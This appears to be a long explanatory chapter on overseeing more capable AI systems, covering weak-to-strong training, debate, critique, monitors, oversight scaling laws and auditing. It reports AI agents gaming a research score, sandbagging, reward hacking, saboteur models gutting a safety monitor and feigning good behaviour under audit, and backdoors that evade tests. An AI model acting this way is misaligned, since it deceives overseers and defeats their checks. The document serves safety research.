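Eliciting a model's knowledge works best when what the overseers want is also what is most salient to the model. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods in cases where it isn't. Both methods are meant for hard questions that lack reliable labels. The first trains a model on easy questions, which people can label correctly, in the hope that it will generalize to hard ones. The second, unsupervised elicitation, uses no labels and looks for answers that are consistent with each other or with the model's internal activations.

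The researchers asked Meta's Llama 3.1 models to judge political statements from a fact-checking website. The statements' accuracy and political leaning varied independently. Most methods picked up political leaning, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. Similarly, toxicity in online comments obscured the other qualities the researchers asked about. They also added distractions to school maths problems, for example by having a character in the prompt agree with one of two solutions. Results were worse when the distraction stood out more to the model.

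That last case would be dangerous in a teacher. A model that has learned to say what a person agrees with, rather than what is true, will look excellent to that person, and its lessons will spread that person's errors.

Their other tests also resemble a safety team's situation. In one, 99% or even all of the computer commands used for training were safe, as might be the case with real data, and the methods had to learn to detect malicious commands. Another mixed maths problems with political opinions, which have no correct answer, to test whether the methods were confident only about the maths. Every method did significantly worse on the difficult datasets than on ordinary ones. Combining the two approaches or pooling several predictors helped only partly.

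A change of subject matter can be just as damaging. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that plain weak-to-strong training often left the strong model worse than its supervisors when the data in use differed from the training data. The paper proposes RAVEN, which trains on several weak supervisors at once and learns how much weight to give each one. RAVEN beat the alternatives by more than 30% on the shifted tasks. For a laboratory, this suggests collecting judgements from several overseers who ideally make different mistakes, though doing so won't help much with a mistake they all share.

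### Handing the research to AI agents

In April 2026, before its work on training out ten kinds of misbehaviour, Anthropic published a project in which AI agents looked for better weak-to-strong methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) gives the technical account, and *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the same work for general readers. The researchers picked the problem partly because PGR gives the agents a single number to improve.

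The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace, and they shared a forum for findings and a store of code. They invented methods, ran experiments and sent their predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR without revealing the correct labels. The weak supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong model was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was again to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

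Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. In five more days the agents reached 0.97, almost the full ability of the strong model. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or roughly $22 an hour. The agents did best when each started from a different vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data. Without the suggestions, they soon converged on similar ideas but still ended at nearly three times the human score.

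The comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they are. The researchers tuned methods from earlier papers, while the agents could try anything. At eight hours a day, two people working for seven days put in about 112 hours, a seventh of what the agents had. Most importantly, the agents could get a score as often as they wanted. If someone tries a thousand methods on the same test and keeps the best, part of the winning score is luck. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring made their test set in effect a validation set, which developers use to choose between methods but don't rely on for a final result.

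One of the better methods, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the supervisor as a witness who is more reliable on some questions than on others. It starts with the strong model's own opinion, estimates how trustworthy the supervisor is on each example, and combines the two by Bayes' rule. Suppose that the strong model thinks there is an 80% chance that reply A is better, and the supervisor says B. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on questions of this kind, the probability of A becomes

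(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73,

so A remains the favourite. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, the probability falls to about 0.31 and the label changes to B. The method trains the strong model on these corrected labels, uses the improved model to re-estimate the supervisor's reliability, and does the whole thing once more.

Another method reached 0.93. It searches the strong model's activations for a direction that seems to separate better replies from worse ones, then gives more weight to examples where that direction and the supervisor agree. Finally, it adjusts the model to give confident verdicts that stay the same regardless of the order of the two replies.

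Both methods rely less on the supervisor and more on the strong model. This makes sense for recovering ability, because the strong model has more knowledge. But if a safety team is worried about the strong model's values, these methods would leave more of the decision to the model it is worried about.

### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On maths questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the strong model to choose it every time, ignoring the supervisor. On coding questions, where the task was to judge whether a program worked, agents ran the programs against tests. They also worked out which programs came from the same AI model and which models tended to write correct ones.

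Some agents exploited the scoring. An agent could learn the correct label for a question by changing only that answer and checking whether the PGR went up. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure of. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random starting points, kept the one that happened to score best, and used it to train the next generation.

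Anthropic detected and disqualified the gamed entries, so the headline figure doesn't include them. But none of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was very strict, around ten across hundreds of hours of work. At any practical limit, the agents just used their submissions more carefully.

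This is some of the more direct evidence on how a capable teacher might behave if overseers trained it to maximise a score. The agents didn't need a hidden plan to game the test, because they were trying to increase a number and knew more ways to do it than the test's designers. It is encouraging that the designers could recognise each trick once they saw it, but the experiment was small and had known answers. A teacher rewarded for its students' test results would have much more scope for similar tricks.

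### Whether the new methods travel

To test whether the agents' methods generalised, the researchers applied two of the best to datasets that the agents had not used to develop them. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline on coding. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made performance on coding worse. It relied on the strong model's judgments before training, which were poor on code.

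The researchers also tried one method at commercial scale, applying it to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. It improved performance by at most half a percentage point, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to Wen and colleagues it was the one that treats the supervisor as a witness, which had scored 0.78, not 0.97. The base model's preferences on the commercial data were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect they elicited those preferences poorly, because they asked only for a single letter, A or B, with no reasoning first. The failed trial is therefore weak evidence about larger models, though it fits the agents' habit of exploiting features of the particular data and models they were given.

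People still have to check what such agents produce. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them, which supports Leike's hope that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to do. They don't expect checking to stay this easy if developers reward agents only for results. Later methods may then be hard for anyone to verify, so Wen and colleagues suggest training the agents to keep their work legible.

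### Ability and intentions

All these experiments measure how much of a model's ability a weak supervisor can draw out, but not whether the model has good intentions. PGR compares the model's answers with the correct ones, and a model can answer correctly for many reasons.

Leike's two systems, one that sincerely tries to help and one that only behaves as if it did, could have the same PGR. Even tasks that seem to test morality wouldn't distinguish them. A model can answer questions about ethics well without caring about ethics. It can also predict which reply people will prefer without wanting to give them that reply, and deceiving people requires the same skill.

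Burns and colleagues' plan assumes that a base model, trained only to predict text, is very intelligent but has no long-term goals and isn't trying to deceive anyone. They would draw out its abilities in that state and use them to build an aligned system. They also assume that the first models able to automate alignment research will be only moderately superhuman, and that progress will be gradual enough to leave time to use them. If these assumptions hold, weak supervision could support a teacher modestly more capable than its overseers, but it would still be far from supporting a superintelligent one.

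The method could help overseers check a teacher's work even if it doesn't determine the teacher's intentions. Burns and colleagues suggest drawing out a model's knowledge of whether a piece of code contains a backdoor, or whether a statement is true. Relying on such a model would make a safety team a more capable overseer, so the team could use a more capable teacher without breaking the cap. The model would add to the help already available from debate and machine-written critiques. But the team would have to know that the model's answers reflected its knowledge.

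A sandbagging model would undermine this. Researchers have created artificial cases by training models to give poor answers unless the prompt contains a password. Fine-tuning on just a few high-quality demonstrations usually recovered the hidden ability, and the recovery carried over to other subjects. Reinforcement learning usually worked too, unless the model performed extremely poorly at the start. So hidden ability seems fairly easy to bring out when overseers can supply good answers or reliably recognise them.

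Overseers weaker than the model can't always do either. Their demonstrations contain mistakes, and a model that was deliberately underperforming could imitate those mistakes and still get a perfect training score. The result would look just like an honest failure of weak-to-strong training, in which the strong model learns its supervisor's errors. Sandbagging could also distort the PGR. In the example with scores of 60%, 75% and 90%, suppose the strong model was really capable of 100% and had hidden this while the researchers were measuring its ceiling. The true PGR would be 15/40, or about 0.38, but the researchers would believe it was 0.5.

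Better training methods wouldn't solve the problem if the model could tell training from deployment. It could do its best work during training, leaving nothing to correct, and then hold back again, or do something worse, once it was in use. The laboratory might train its internal model on lessons that the safety team examines closely, and those lessons might be excellent. But if the model could guess which lessons the team would read, their quality would be little evidence about the millions of others. The team would need to draw its checks from ordinary production work and keep them indistinguishable from the rest, and a model more capable than the team might well spot a difference the team had missed.

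## Helping overseers judge a more capable system

A safety team that distrusts a teacher's intentions can still check its work, which is often easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes patience, for example, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 works. If lessons are also easier to check than to produce, a cap at the overseers' own level would be too strict. Whether they are depends on the subject and on how the overseers check. Methods that help people or weaker models judge work beyond their own ability are called "scalable oversight".

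Suppose the internal model in the running example writes a 1,000-step proof in which step 612 doesn't follow from the steps before it. The laboratory wants to use the proof as training data. A proof-checking program could verify each step if the model had written the proof in a formal language, but it used ordinary mathematical prose. The safety team's mathematicians can judge any single step once someone explains it, but they can't follow the whole argument.

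### Debate, critique and decomposition

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards that model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). One copy of the internal model would defend the proof and another would attack it. The attacker claims that step 612 fails. The defender justifies the step with five smaller claims, the attacker disputes one of them, and they continue until the disagreement is small enough for a mathematician on the team to settle.

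A comparison with the theory of computation suggests why the exchange might help. Let H(q, x) be the judge's verdict on a question q after hearing evidence x, with 1 for yes. A single honest speaker can establish a yes if there is some evidence that the judge can check:

∃x H(q, x) = 1.

In a debate the two sides alternate, so the condition becomes

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

The defender has an opening such that, whatever the attacker replies, the defender has an answer, and so on to the end. With perfect debaters, a judge who can do only quick calculations gets the right answer to every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The proposal presents this only as an analogy, because no one expects real models to learn perfect play. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that, for a closely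 related class of problems, the number of bits of the transcript that the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Doubling the length therefore adds a roughly fixed amount of reading.

Debate relies on true claims being easier to defend than false ones, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out. It also relies on the debaters trying to beat each other. Two copies of a teacher with its own aims might argue fiercely about harmless steps and leave a harmful one unchallenged.

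A critique is a debate with only one speech. A model reads the proof and writes its strongest objection, perhaps that step 612 uses a theorem outside the conditions under which it holds, and the mathematicians check that objection. This works only if the critic can find the flaw and the mathematicians verify the objection rather than trust the critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises earlier studies in which machine-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics also invented flaws. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise, so a more capable teacher could be easier or harder to oversee this way.

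Overseers can also break the task into parts small enough to check. In iterated amplification, a close relative of Christiano's ALBA, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, AI assistants answer those, and the person combines the answers. A new model then learns to give the combined answer directly. The safety team might divide the proof into 50 lemmas (intermediate results) of 20 steps each and give each lemma to a trusted model weaker than the teacher. Mathematics is a promising subject for this approach. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites evidence that feedback on each step of a solution trains models significantly better than feedback on the outcome alone.

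This method assumes that the parts are easier than the whole and that sound parts make a sound whole. But a proof can fail even when each part is sound on its own, for example if lemma 3 defines a term in one sense and lemma 40 uses it in another. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the person combines the answers, at least initially. Small error rates also add up. If the trusted model wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps, it will raise about ten false alarms over the whole proof and at most one real one.

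Repeated checks can reduce the opposite error, accepting a false claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes accepting a model's answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If the checks are independent and a false claim has at most an even chance of passing each one, its chance of passing ten is less than one in a thousand.

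### Flaws that nobody can find

A flawed argument may defeat all these methods if even the model that wrote it can't locate the flaw. Suppose the teacher claims that a huge number is prime. It divides the range below the number's square root into 1,000 parts and claims, for each part, that no factor lies there. If the number is the product of two large primes, exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors quickly, so neither the teacher nor its critic can tell which claim is false. In a debate, the critic has to pick one claim to dispute and will almost certainly pick a true one.

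*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. In the prime-number case the quick test settles the matter anyway, but most subjects have no such test. The proposed remedy has the critic estimate how likely each part is to be true, so that it doesn't need to find the false one. If a critic gives each of 1,000 parts a 99.9% chance of being true, and the chances are independent, the chance that the whole argument holds is

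0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

which is a good reason to reject it without knowing where it fails. But the result is very sensitive to the estimates. Raising each one from 99.9% to 99.99% raises the total to about 0.90. For the safety team's proof, this means that a vague sense that something is wrong could be worth a lot, provided the critic can put accurate numbers on it.

### People as judges

Experiments from 2022 to 2024 had mixed results. Short debates between people did not significantly help judges answer questions about a story they could not read in full. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) then found that debate did help when skilled human debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge, though GPT-4 was not good enough to replace them. In 2024, debates between stronger models helped judges who could not see the text, but helped less, and less reliably, when the judge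 could see everything. Some of the earlier success therefore probably came from debaters showing judges evidence they lacked, which doesn't help a mathematician who has the whole proof but can't follow it.

Nobody can yet test people against a superhuman model, so researchers have to imitate the capability gap, either by hiding information from human judges or by using a weak AI as the judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* explains that judges who lack information can still reason as well as before, while a weak AI may reason too poorly to follow any argument. Neither setup necessarily resembles a person facing a superintelligence.

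In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose technologies their judges were unlikely to know, and hid no information from them. Human participants picked the true statement from a pair, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. The researchers arranged for about half to start with a mistaken belief about the technology. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single copy argued for one of the two answers, an arrangement known as consultancy, accuracy showed no real change (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

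Debate clearly corrected some mistaken beliefs, but the resulting accuracy of 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Pooling several people's judgements by weighted voting did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion was less dependable. In panels of similar judges, a minority was more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one, though the reverse was true in diverse panels.

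A debater can also win by style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, heavier in jargon, subtly fallacious, or built around an early impression. The rewritten side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. On average, the rewriting moved judgements 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it. None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect alone. The average may also overstate the effect of an arbitrary change of style, because the researchers kept only debates in which the rewriting swayed at least one AI judge. But training a teacher against human judges for long enough would also select for such techniques, and would probably find more persuasive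 ones.

Overseers may simply believe the model. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question an AI model that they knew was usually, but not always, right. They answered correctly 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. The model was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers without a conversation.

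Half the participants first read machine-written arguments for both answers, which is close to a one-round debate. Their overall accuracy was not significantly better, but they did better on the questions the model got wrong. That second result is the one that matters to a safety team, because a reviewer who accepts every lesson from a 75% accurate teacher is also 75% accurate but catches no bad lessons.

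In a second study, 106 people spent around 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online after reading GPT-4's answer. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list didn't help, as people who received it scored 73% and the others scored 74%. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. More time and a search engine are therefore not enough to make someone an independent check of the model.

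Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an optimistic 2022 experiment in which people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants did worse when they talked with the model for longer. Much of their success could have come from answering the questions they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, and there would be very few such things with a superintelligent teacher.

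### AI models as judges

No safety team could judge millions of debates, so trusted AI models would have to judge most of them. Carro and colleagues found that debate did not consistently help such judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Elasky and colleagues had a stronger model solve programming problems or visual logic puzzles, another copy of it criticise the solution, and a weaker model judge whether the solution was right. The critic was free to agree with the solution. The judge was scored on a scale that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five model pairs and made no difference for the other two.

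The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairs where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had a critic to summarise. With only five pairs, this is still a hypothesis, but the safety team can test it before relying on a critic, at least on proofs it already knows to be right or wrong.

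Where debate worked, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions, reducing that error by 7 to 10 percentage points. This is usually the more harmful error in training data, because accepting a bad proof teaches the student its mistake, while rejecting a good one only loses a lesson. Rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit of a full debate, so the team probably has the resources to have every lesson critiqued.

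Rebuttals may matter more when the debate provides the training signal. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash models on hard maths problems, using the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to hack its reward by writing wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the same model also learned to criticise its own solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. With a weaker judge, the hacking began sooner, but an extra round of rebuttal made up for it.

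Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. This is a form of PGR measured from the baseline instead of the judge's own score. The small gain in peak accuracy matters less than the fact that accuracy stayed near its peak, because overseers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

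Critics can hack the judge as well. In preliminary runs, they wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. The researchers prevented this by penalising critiques over a word limit, which they varied from 50 to 150. They expect debate training to end in judge-hacking unless something restricts the players, but acknowledge that a tight limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle flaw. The judge also had to decide only whether the final answer was correct, so it would have passed a flawed proof of a true theorem, even though the reasoning is what a student needs to learn from a proof.

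### Telling the judge what to compare

A judge may fail because nobody has told it what to look for. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested nine language models as monitors. In each case, an assistant gave a customer a personal detail, and the monitor had to decide whether the detail belonged to another customer. Xu controlled how much the text gave away, measured by the statistical distance T between innocent and leaking texts, which ranges from 0 to 1. A monitor that sees a single text can be right at most (1 + T)/2 of the time.

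In the easiest case T was 1, because the leaked detail was always of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every leak without a false alarm. The nine models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. Xu found no link between the size of a model's shortfall and its general capability, although only a very strong link would show up in a sample of nine.

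Xu then added one sentence asking whether the detail was of the right kind for the request. Among the seven models tested both ways, average accuracy rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which cut the average error rate by 61%. Most of the errors were therefore not due to a lack of ability. The models were mostly old by late 2026, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 among the strongest, and newer ones may need less prompting.

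When T was 0, the extra sentence made no difference, as the formula requires, because the text contained nothing to find. Asking models to imagine how the assistant would have answered in other circumstances left them at 50.4%. Running the assistant again and giving the models a rule for comparing the two answers brought them to 90.0%. A more capable judge would not have helped without the second run. Similarly, a safety team may learn more by having the teacher prove the same theorem again under different conditions than by assigning a better judge to the first proof.

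Overseers checking the proof would do better to ask specific questions, such as whether each theorem's conditions hold wherever the proof uses it, than to ask "Is anything wrong?" But specific questions can miss problems they don't cover. When Xu let leaks appear in a second place, monitors told to compare only the requested detail caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but only 1.4% of those elsewhere. Monitors told to report any difference caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of innocent cases. Overseers can write good instructions for mistakes they foresee, but a much more capable teacher is likely to make, or plant, others.

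AI judges can miss simple flaws, as Xu's preparations showed. Two leading models certified an early version of the test as sound. A simple count then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, which gave the answer away. Correcting this flaw overturned three of the study's original findings.

### Oversight as a game

The experiments so far say little about how oversight changes as the capability gap widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, who tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, who tries to get away with it. They measure skill in Elo points, the system used to rank chess players. A Guard with rating G beats a Houdini with rating H with probability

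p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%. A Guard 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9%.

Each model has three ratings. Its general rating comes from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Its ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini come from its results in the particular game. Engels and colleagues propose that skill in a game depends on general ability g as follows:

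skill = E₁ when g ≤ g₁,
skill = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g₁ < g < g₂,
skill = E₂ when g ≥ g₂.

Below g₁ the player is too weak to play sensibly, so a little more general ability doesn't improve its skill. Between the two thresholds, each point of general ability adds α points of skill. Above g₂ the player has mastered the game and more ability doesn't help, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. The researchers found both plateaus in a simple counting game where models wrote programs that took turns adding 1 to 4 to a total, each trying to reach 21 first.

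A superintelligent teacher's advantage over its overseers depends on where each side's skill plateaus. If a moderately capable model can already hide flaws in a certain kind of lesson as well as any model can, a superintelligence would be no better at it, and overseers could catch up. But if the overseers' ability to find flaws plateaus first, the teacher's lead keeps growing. Nobody knows which of these cases applies to which kinds of lesson.

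Engels and colleagues tested up to 14 models from early 2025 or earlier in four games. They used the results to estimate how often a Guard would successfully oversee a Houdini 400 general points ahead of it, with the best number of intermediate steps.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
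| Mafia | Work out, with other players, who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is almost no better than chance, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. It looks much better than the results for the other games, but a random player hardly ever wins those. More encouragingly, debate judges improved with general ability, while debaters' power to mislead them stayed about the same.

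The backdoor game is the one that most resembles a teacher hiding something in a lesson. The Houdini had to change a program so that it still passed its original tests but failed on an input the Houdini had chosen, and the Guard had to notice. Greater capability helped the Guard little but helped the Houdini a great deal, because more capable Houdinis produced more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker Houdinis. This is some evidence that greater capability doesn't automatically mean better concealment, at least among models of that generation.

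These percentages are rough. The tested models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, so every figure for a 400-point gap extrapolates the fitted lines and assumes that neither side reaches a plateau. The models misbehaved because the researchers told them to, and the backdoors were often obvious to people. In debate, the researchers assumed that the two debaters would really oppose each other. The large differences in success rate between tasks are better supported than the rate for any one task.

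### A chain of overseers

A wide capability gap between overseer and system may be easier to manage in stages. In nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Adding stages makes each oversight task easier, but it also adds opportunities to fail, because every stage has to succeed.

Invented numbers show how the two effects trade off. Suppose that the teacher is 400 general points ahead of the overseers, and that a point of general ability is worth one point of skill to either side. Suppose also that the game favours oversight, so that at equal general ability the Guard has a 400-point advantage. If n equal steps divide the gap, each Guard faces a Houdini 400/n points ahead in general ability and has a net advantage of 400 − 400/n. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is

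p(n) = [1 / (1 + 10^((400/n − 400)/400))]ⁿ.

With one step, the teacher's lead exactly cancels the Guard's advantage, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50. With two steps, each Guard has a net advantage of 200 points and succeeds with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.760, so the chance that both succeed is 0.760² ≈ 0.58.

| Steps | Gap at each step | Guard's net advantage | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
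|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 0.760 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 133 | 267 | 0.823 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 100 | 300 | 0.849 | 0.52 |

Two steps give the chain its best chance of success. Adding more makes each step safer, but a Guard with a 400-point advantage loses one game in 11 even against a Houdini of equal general ability, so the risk per step never falls below 9%. With ten steps, the chain succeeds only about 31% of the time.

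The Guard's advantage matters much more than the number of steps. If that advantage were 800 points, one step would succeed 91% of the time and two steps 94%. With no advantage, those rates would fall to 9% and 6%. Engels and colleagues likewise found that when the game favours the Houdini, adding intermediate overseers lowers the chance of success.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps are independent. If both steps fail under the same conditions, the two-step chain could succeed as often as 76% of the time. If the failures never coincide, it succeeds only 52% of the time. The calculation also leaves out a risk that real chains share with ALBA, which is that a model might pass its check with a small bias that nobody notices and then be a worse Guard than its rating suggests.

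A laboratory would also have to repeat the process with each new generation of teacher. If each round had a 10% chance of an irreversible failure, the chance of getting through seven rounds without one would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

### How far ahead a teacher may be

The Elo formula turns the question of a teacher cap into one about each task. Let a be the overseers' advantage in Elo points at equal general ability, and P the success rate they require. With a single step, and the same assumption that a point of ability is worth a point of skill, the largest gap they can tolerate is

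gap = a − 400 log₁₀(P / (1 − P)).

If they require a 90% success rate, the second term is about 382 points. The teacher can then be up to 418 points ahead of its overseers if their advantage is 800, but only 18 points ahead if it is 400. With no advantage, the teacher would have to be at least 382 points weaker than its overseers. A higher standard lowers all three limits, because the second term rises to about 1,600 for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

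The right cap on the teacher's capability therefore depends on the task, and would match the overseers' level only by chance. It can be higher for work that is easy to check, such as a program with thorough tests. It should be lower where the teacher can mislead people of equal ability, as may be the case with advice on ethics or strategy. The ordering student ≤ teacher ≤ overseers would then become student ≤ teacher ≤ overseers + margin, where the margin is positive for the first kind of task and negative for the second.

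The margin would also change over time. If a trusted critic that checks each step raised the overseers' advantage on proofs from 400 to 800, the laboratory could let a more capable teacher write them. If teachers then learned to exploit the judge's bias toward long arguments, the margin would have to shrink again. Good oversight methods therefore let the laboratory adjust the cap over time, as long as overseers measure the advantage using people or models that actively try to deceive the judge, since measuring it on honest work would make the margin too large.

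Debate, critique and decomposition can show that a step in a proof is wrong, but they can't show that a correct proof is harmless to learn from. If the teacher and student share a base model, training on a correct proof might still pass on one of the teacher's traits to the student, and a critic would have no error to point out.

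## Checking the student instead of the teacher

Testing the student directly might make a cap unnecessary, because any trait that a correct proof passes on must end up in the student. The safety team knows more than this public model, has its weights, and can question it any number of times.

But overseers who are more capable than a model can still miss things in it. A combination lock is much simpler than a person, yet a person who doesn't know the combination still has to try the possibilities one by one. How much the student's weakness helps the overseers depends on which check they use and whether someone has deliberately hidden something in the student.

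### Ordinary tests and hostile ones

In behavioural tests, the team gives the student many questions or tasks and grades what it does. These tests work well for finding common faults. If the team runs n tests that resemble the conversations the model will have in use and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 tests without a failure, that limit is about 3 in 10,000, so a model that handles 10 million conversations a day could still fail in 3,000 of them.

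This reasoning doesn't apply to a backdoor, because the tests are unlikely to include its trigger. If the trigger is a string of 16 random letters, there are 26¹⁶, or about 4 × 10²², possible strings. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that typical evaluations can miss backdoors. In their experiments, a model with a backdoor did about as well on standard benchmarks as one without.

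Adversarial testers invent situations that might tempt a bad model to misbehave, put the model under pressure and investigate anything odd. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tried this on five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, two harmless and three trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. They made the saboteurs by instructing a copy of the model to commit sabotage, recording what it did, deleting the instruction and the private reasoning, and training on the rest. This is distillation from a malicious teacher with the same base model as its students, although some of the recordings showed the sabotage openly.

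An automated tool called Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor used them to judge which of five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly within two hours. In one conversation, a saboteur that was supposed to repair a crashing safety monitor emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported the problem fixed.

The tool alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It nearly always flagged sabotage correctly in individual conversations, but its overall summary lost this evidence among thousands of other conversations. Two saboteurs had average scores like those of the harmless models, so a safety team that read only the averages would have missed them.

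These saboteurs had no training in concealment, but one of them still came close to passing a test on purpose. When someone without authority ordered it to release another model, it wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was sabotage. It considered whether the order was a test, noted that refusing might earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later, and then refused. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have marked it as good behaviour.

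Treutlein and colleagues did not test models that hide their aims or reliably recognise an audit. A student weaker than its overseers should be worse at both than a strong model, which is an advantage of inspecting the student. But a student with a backdoor can pass a test without recognising it, because it behaves well whenever the trigger is absent.

### Inside the student, and before and after training

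Anthropic warns of models that are "right for the wrong reasons", which behave well but hide a bad aim. Overseers can look for such an aim in the model's activations. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents activations as a combination of features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable idea. Overseers can then see which features are active during a suspicious answer, or search the training data for documents that activate a suspicious feature.

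In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a secret aim and challenged four teams to discover it. They first trained the model on AI-written documents about 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws and to keep quiet about its aim. The model also began to exploit the other five, so it had apparently learned a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models liked, even when users would not want it.

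Three of the four teams uncovered this aim. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers. All three found the small set of documents that described the flaws. Some used sparse autoencoder features, and some drew information out of the model with repeated questions. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, but Marks and colleagues later found that a simpler search for documents by meaning would have been enough.

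The exercise shows that inspection can work even on a model trained to resist questioning. But it was probably easier than a real case, because the documents explicitly stated the facts the secret aim depended on. If a student had picked up a trait from lists of numbers, there would be no such documents to find. Four teams are also too few to show which techniques work best. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have since released a similar model for others to practise on, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

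The safety team can also compare the student before and after the lessons, which narrows the search to what the lessons changed. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) cites research in which a subliminally learned trait showed clearly in the changes to the student's activations.

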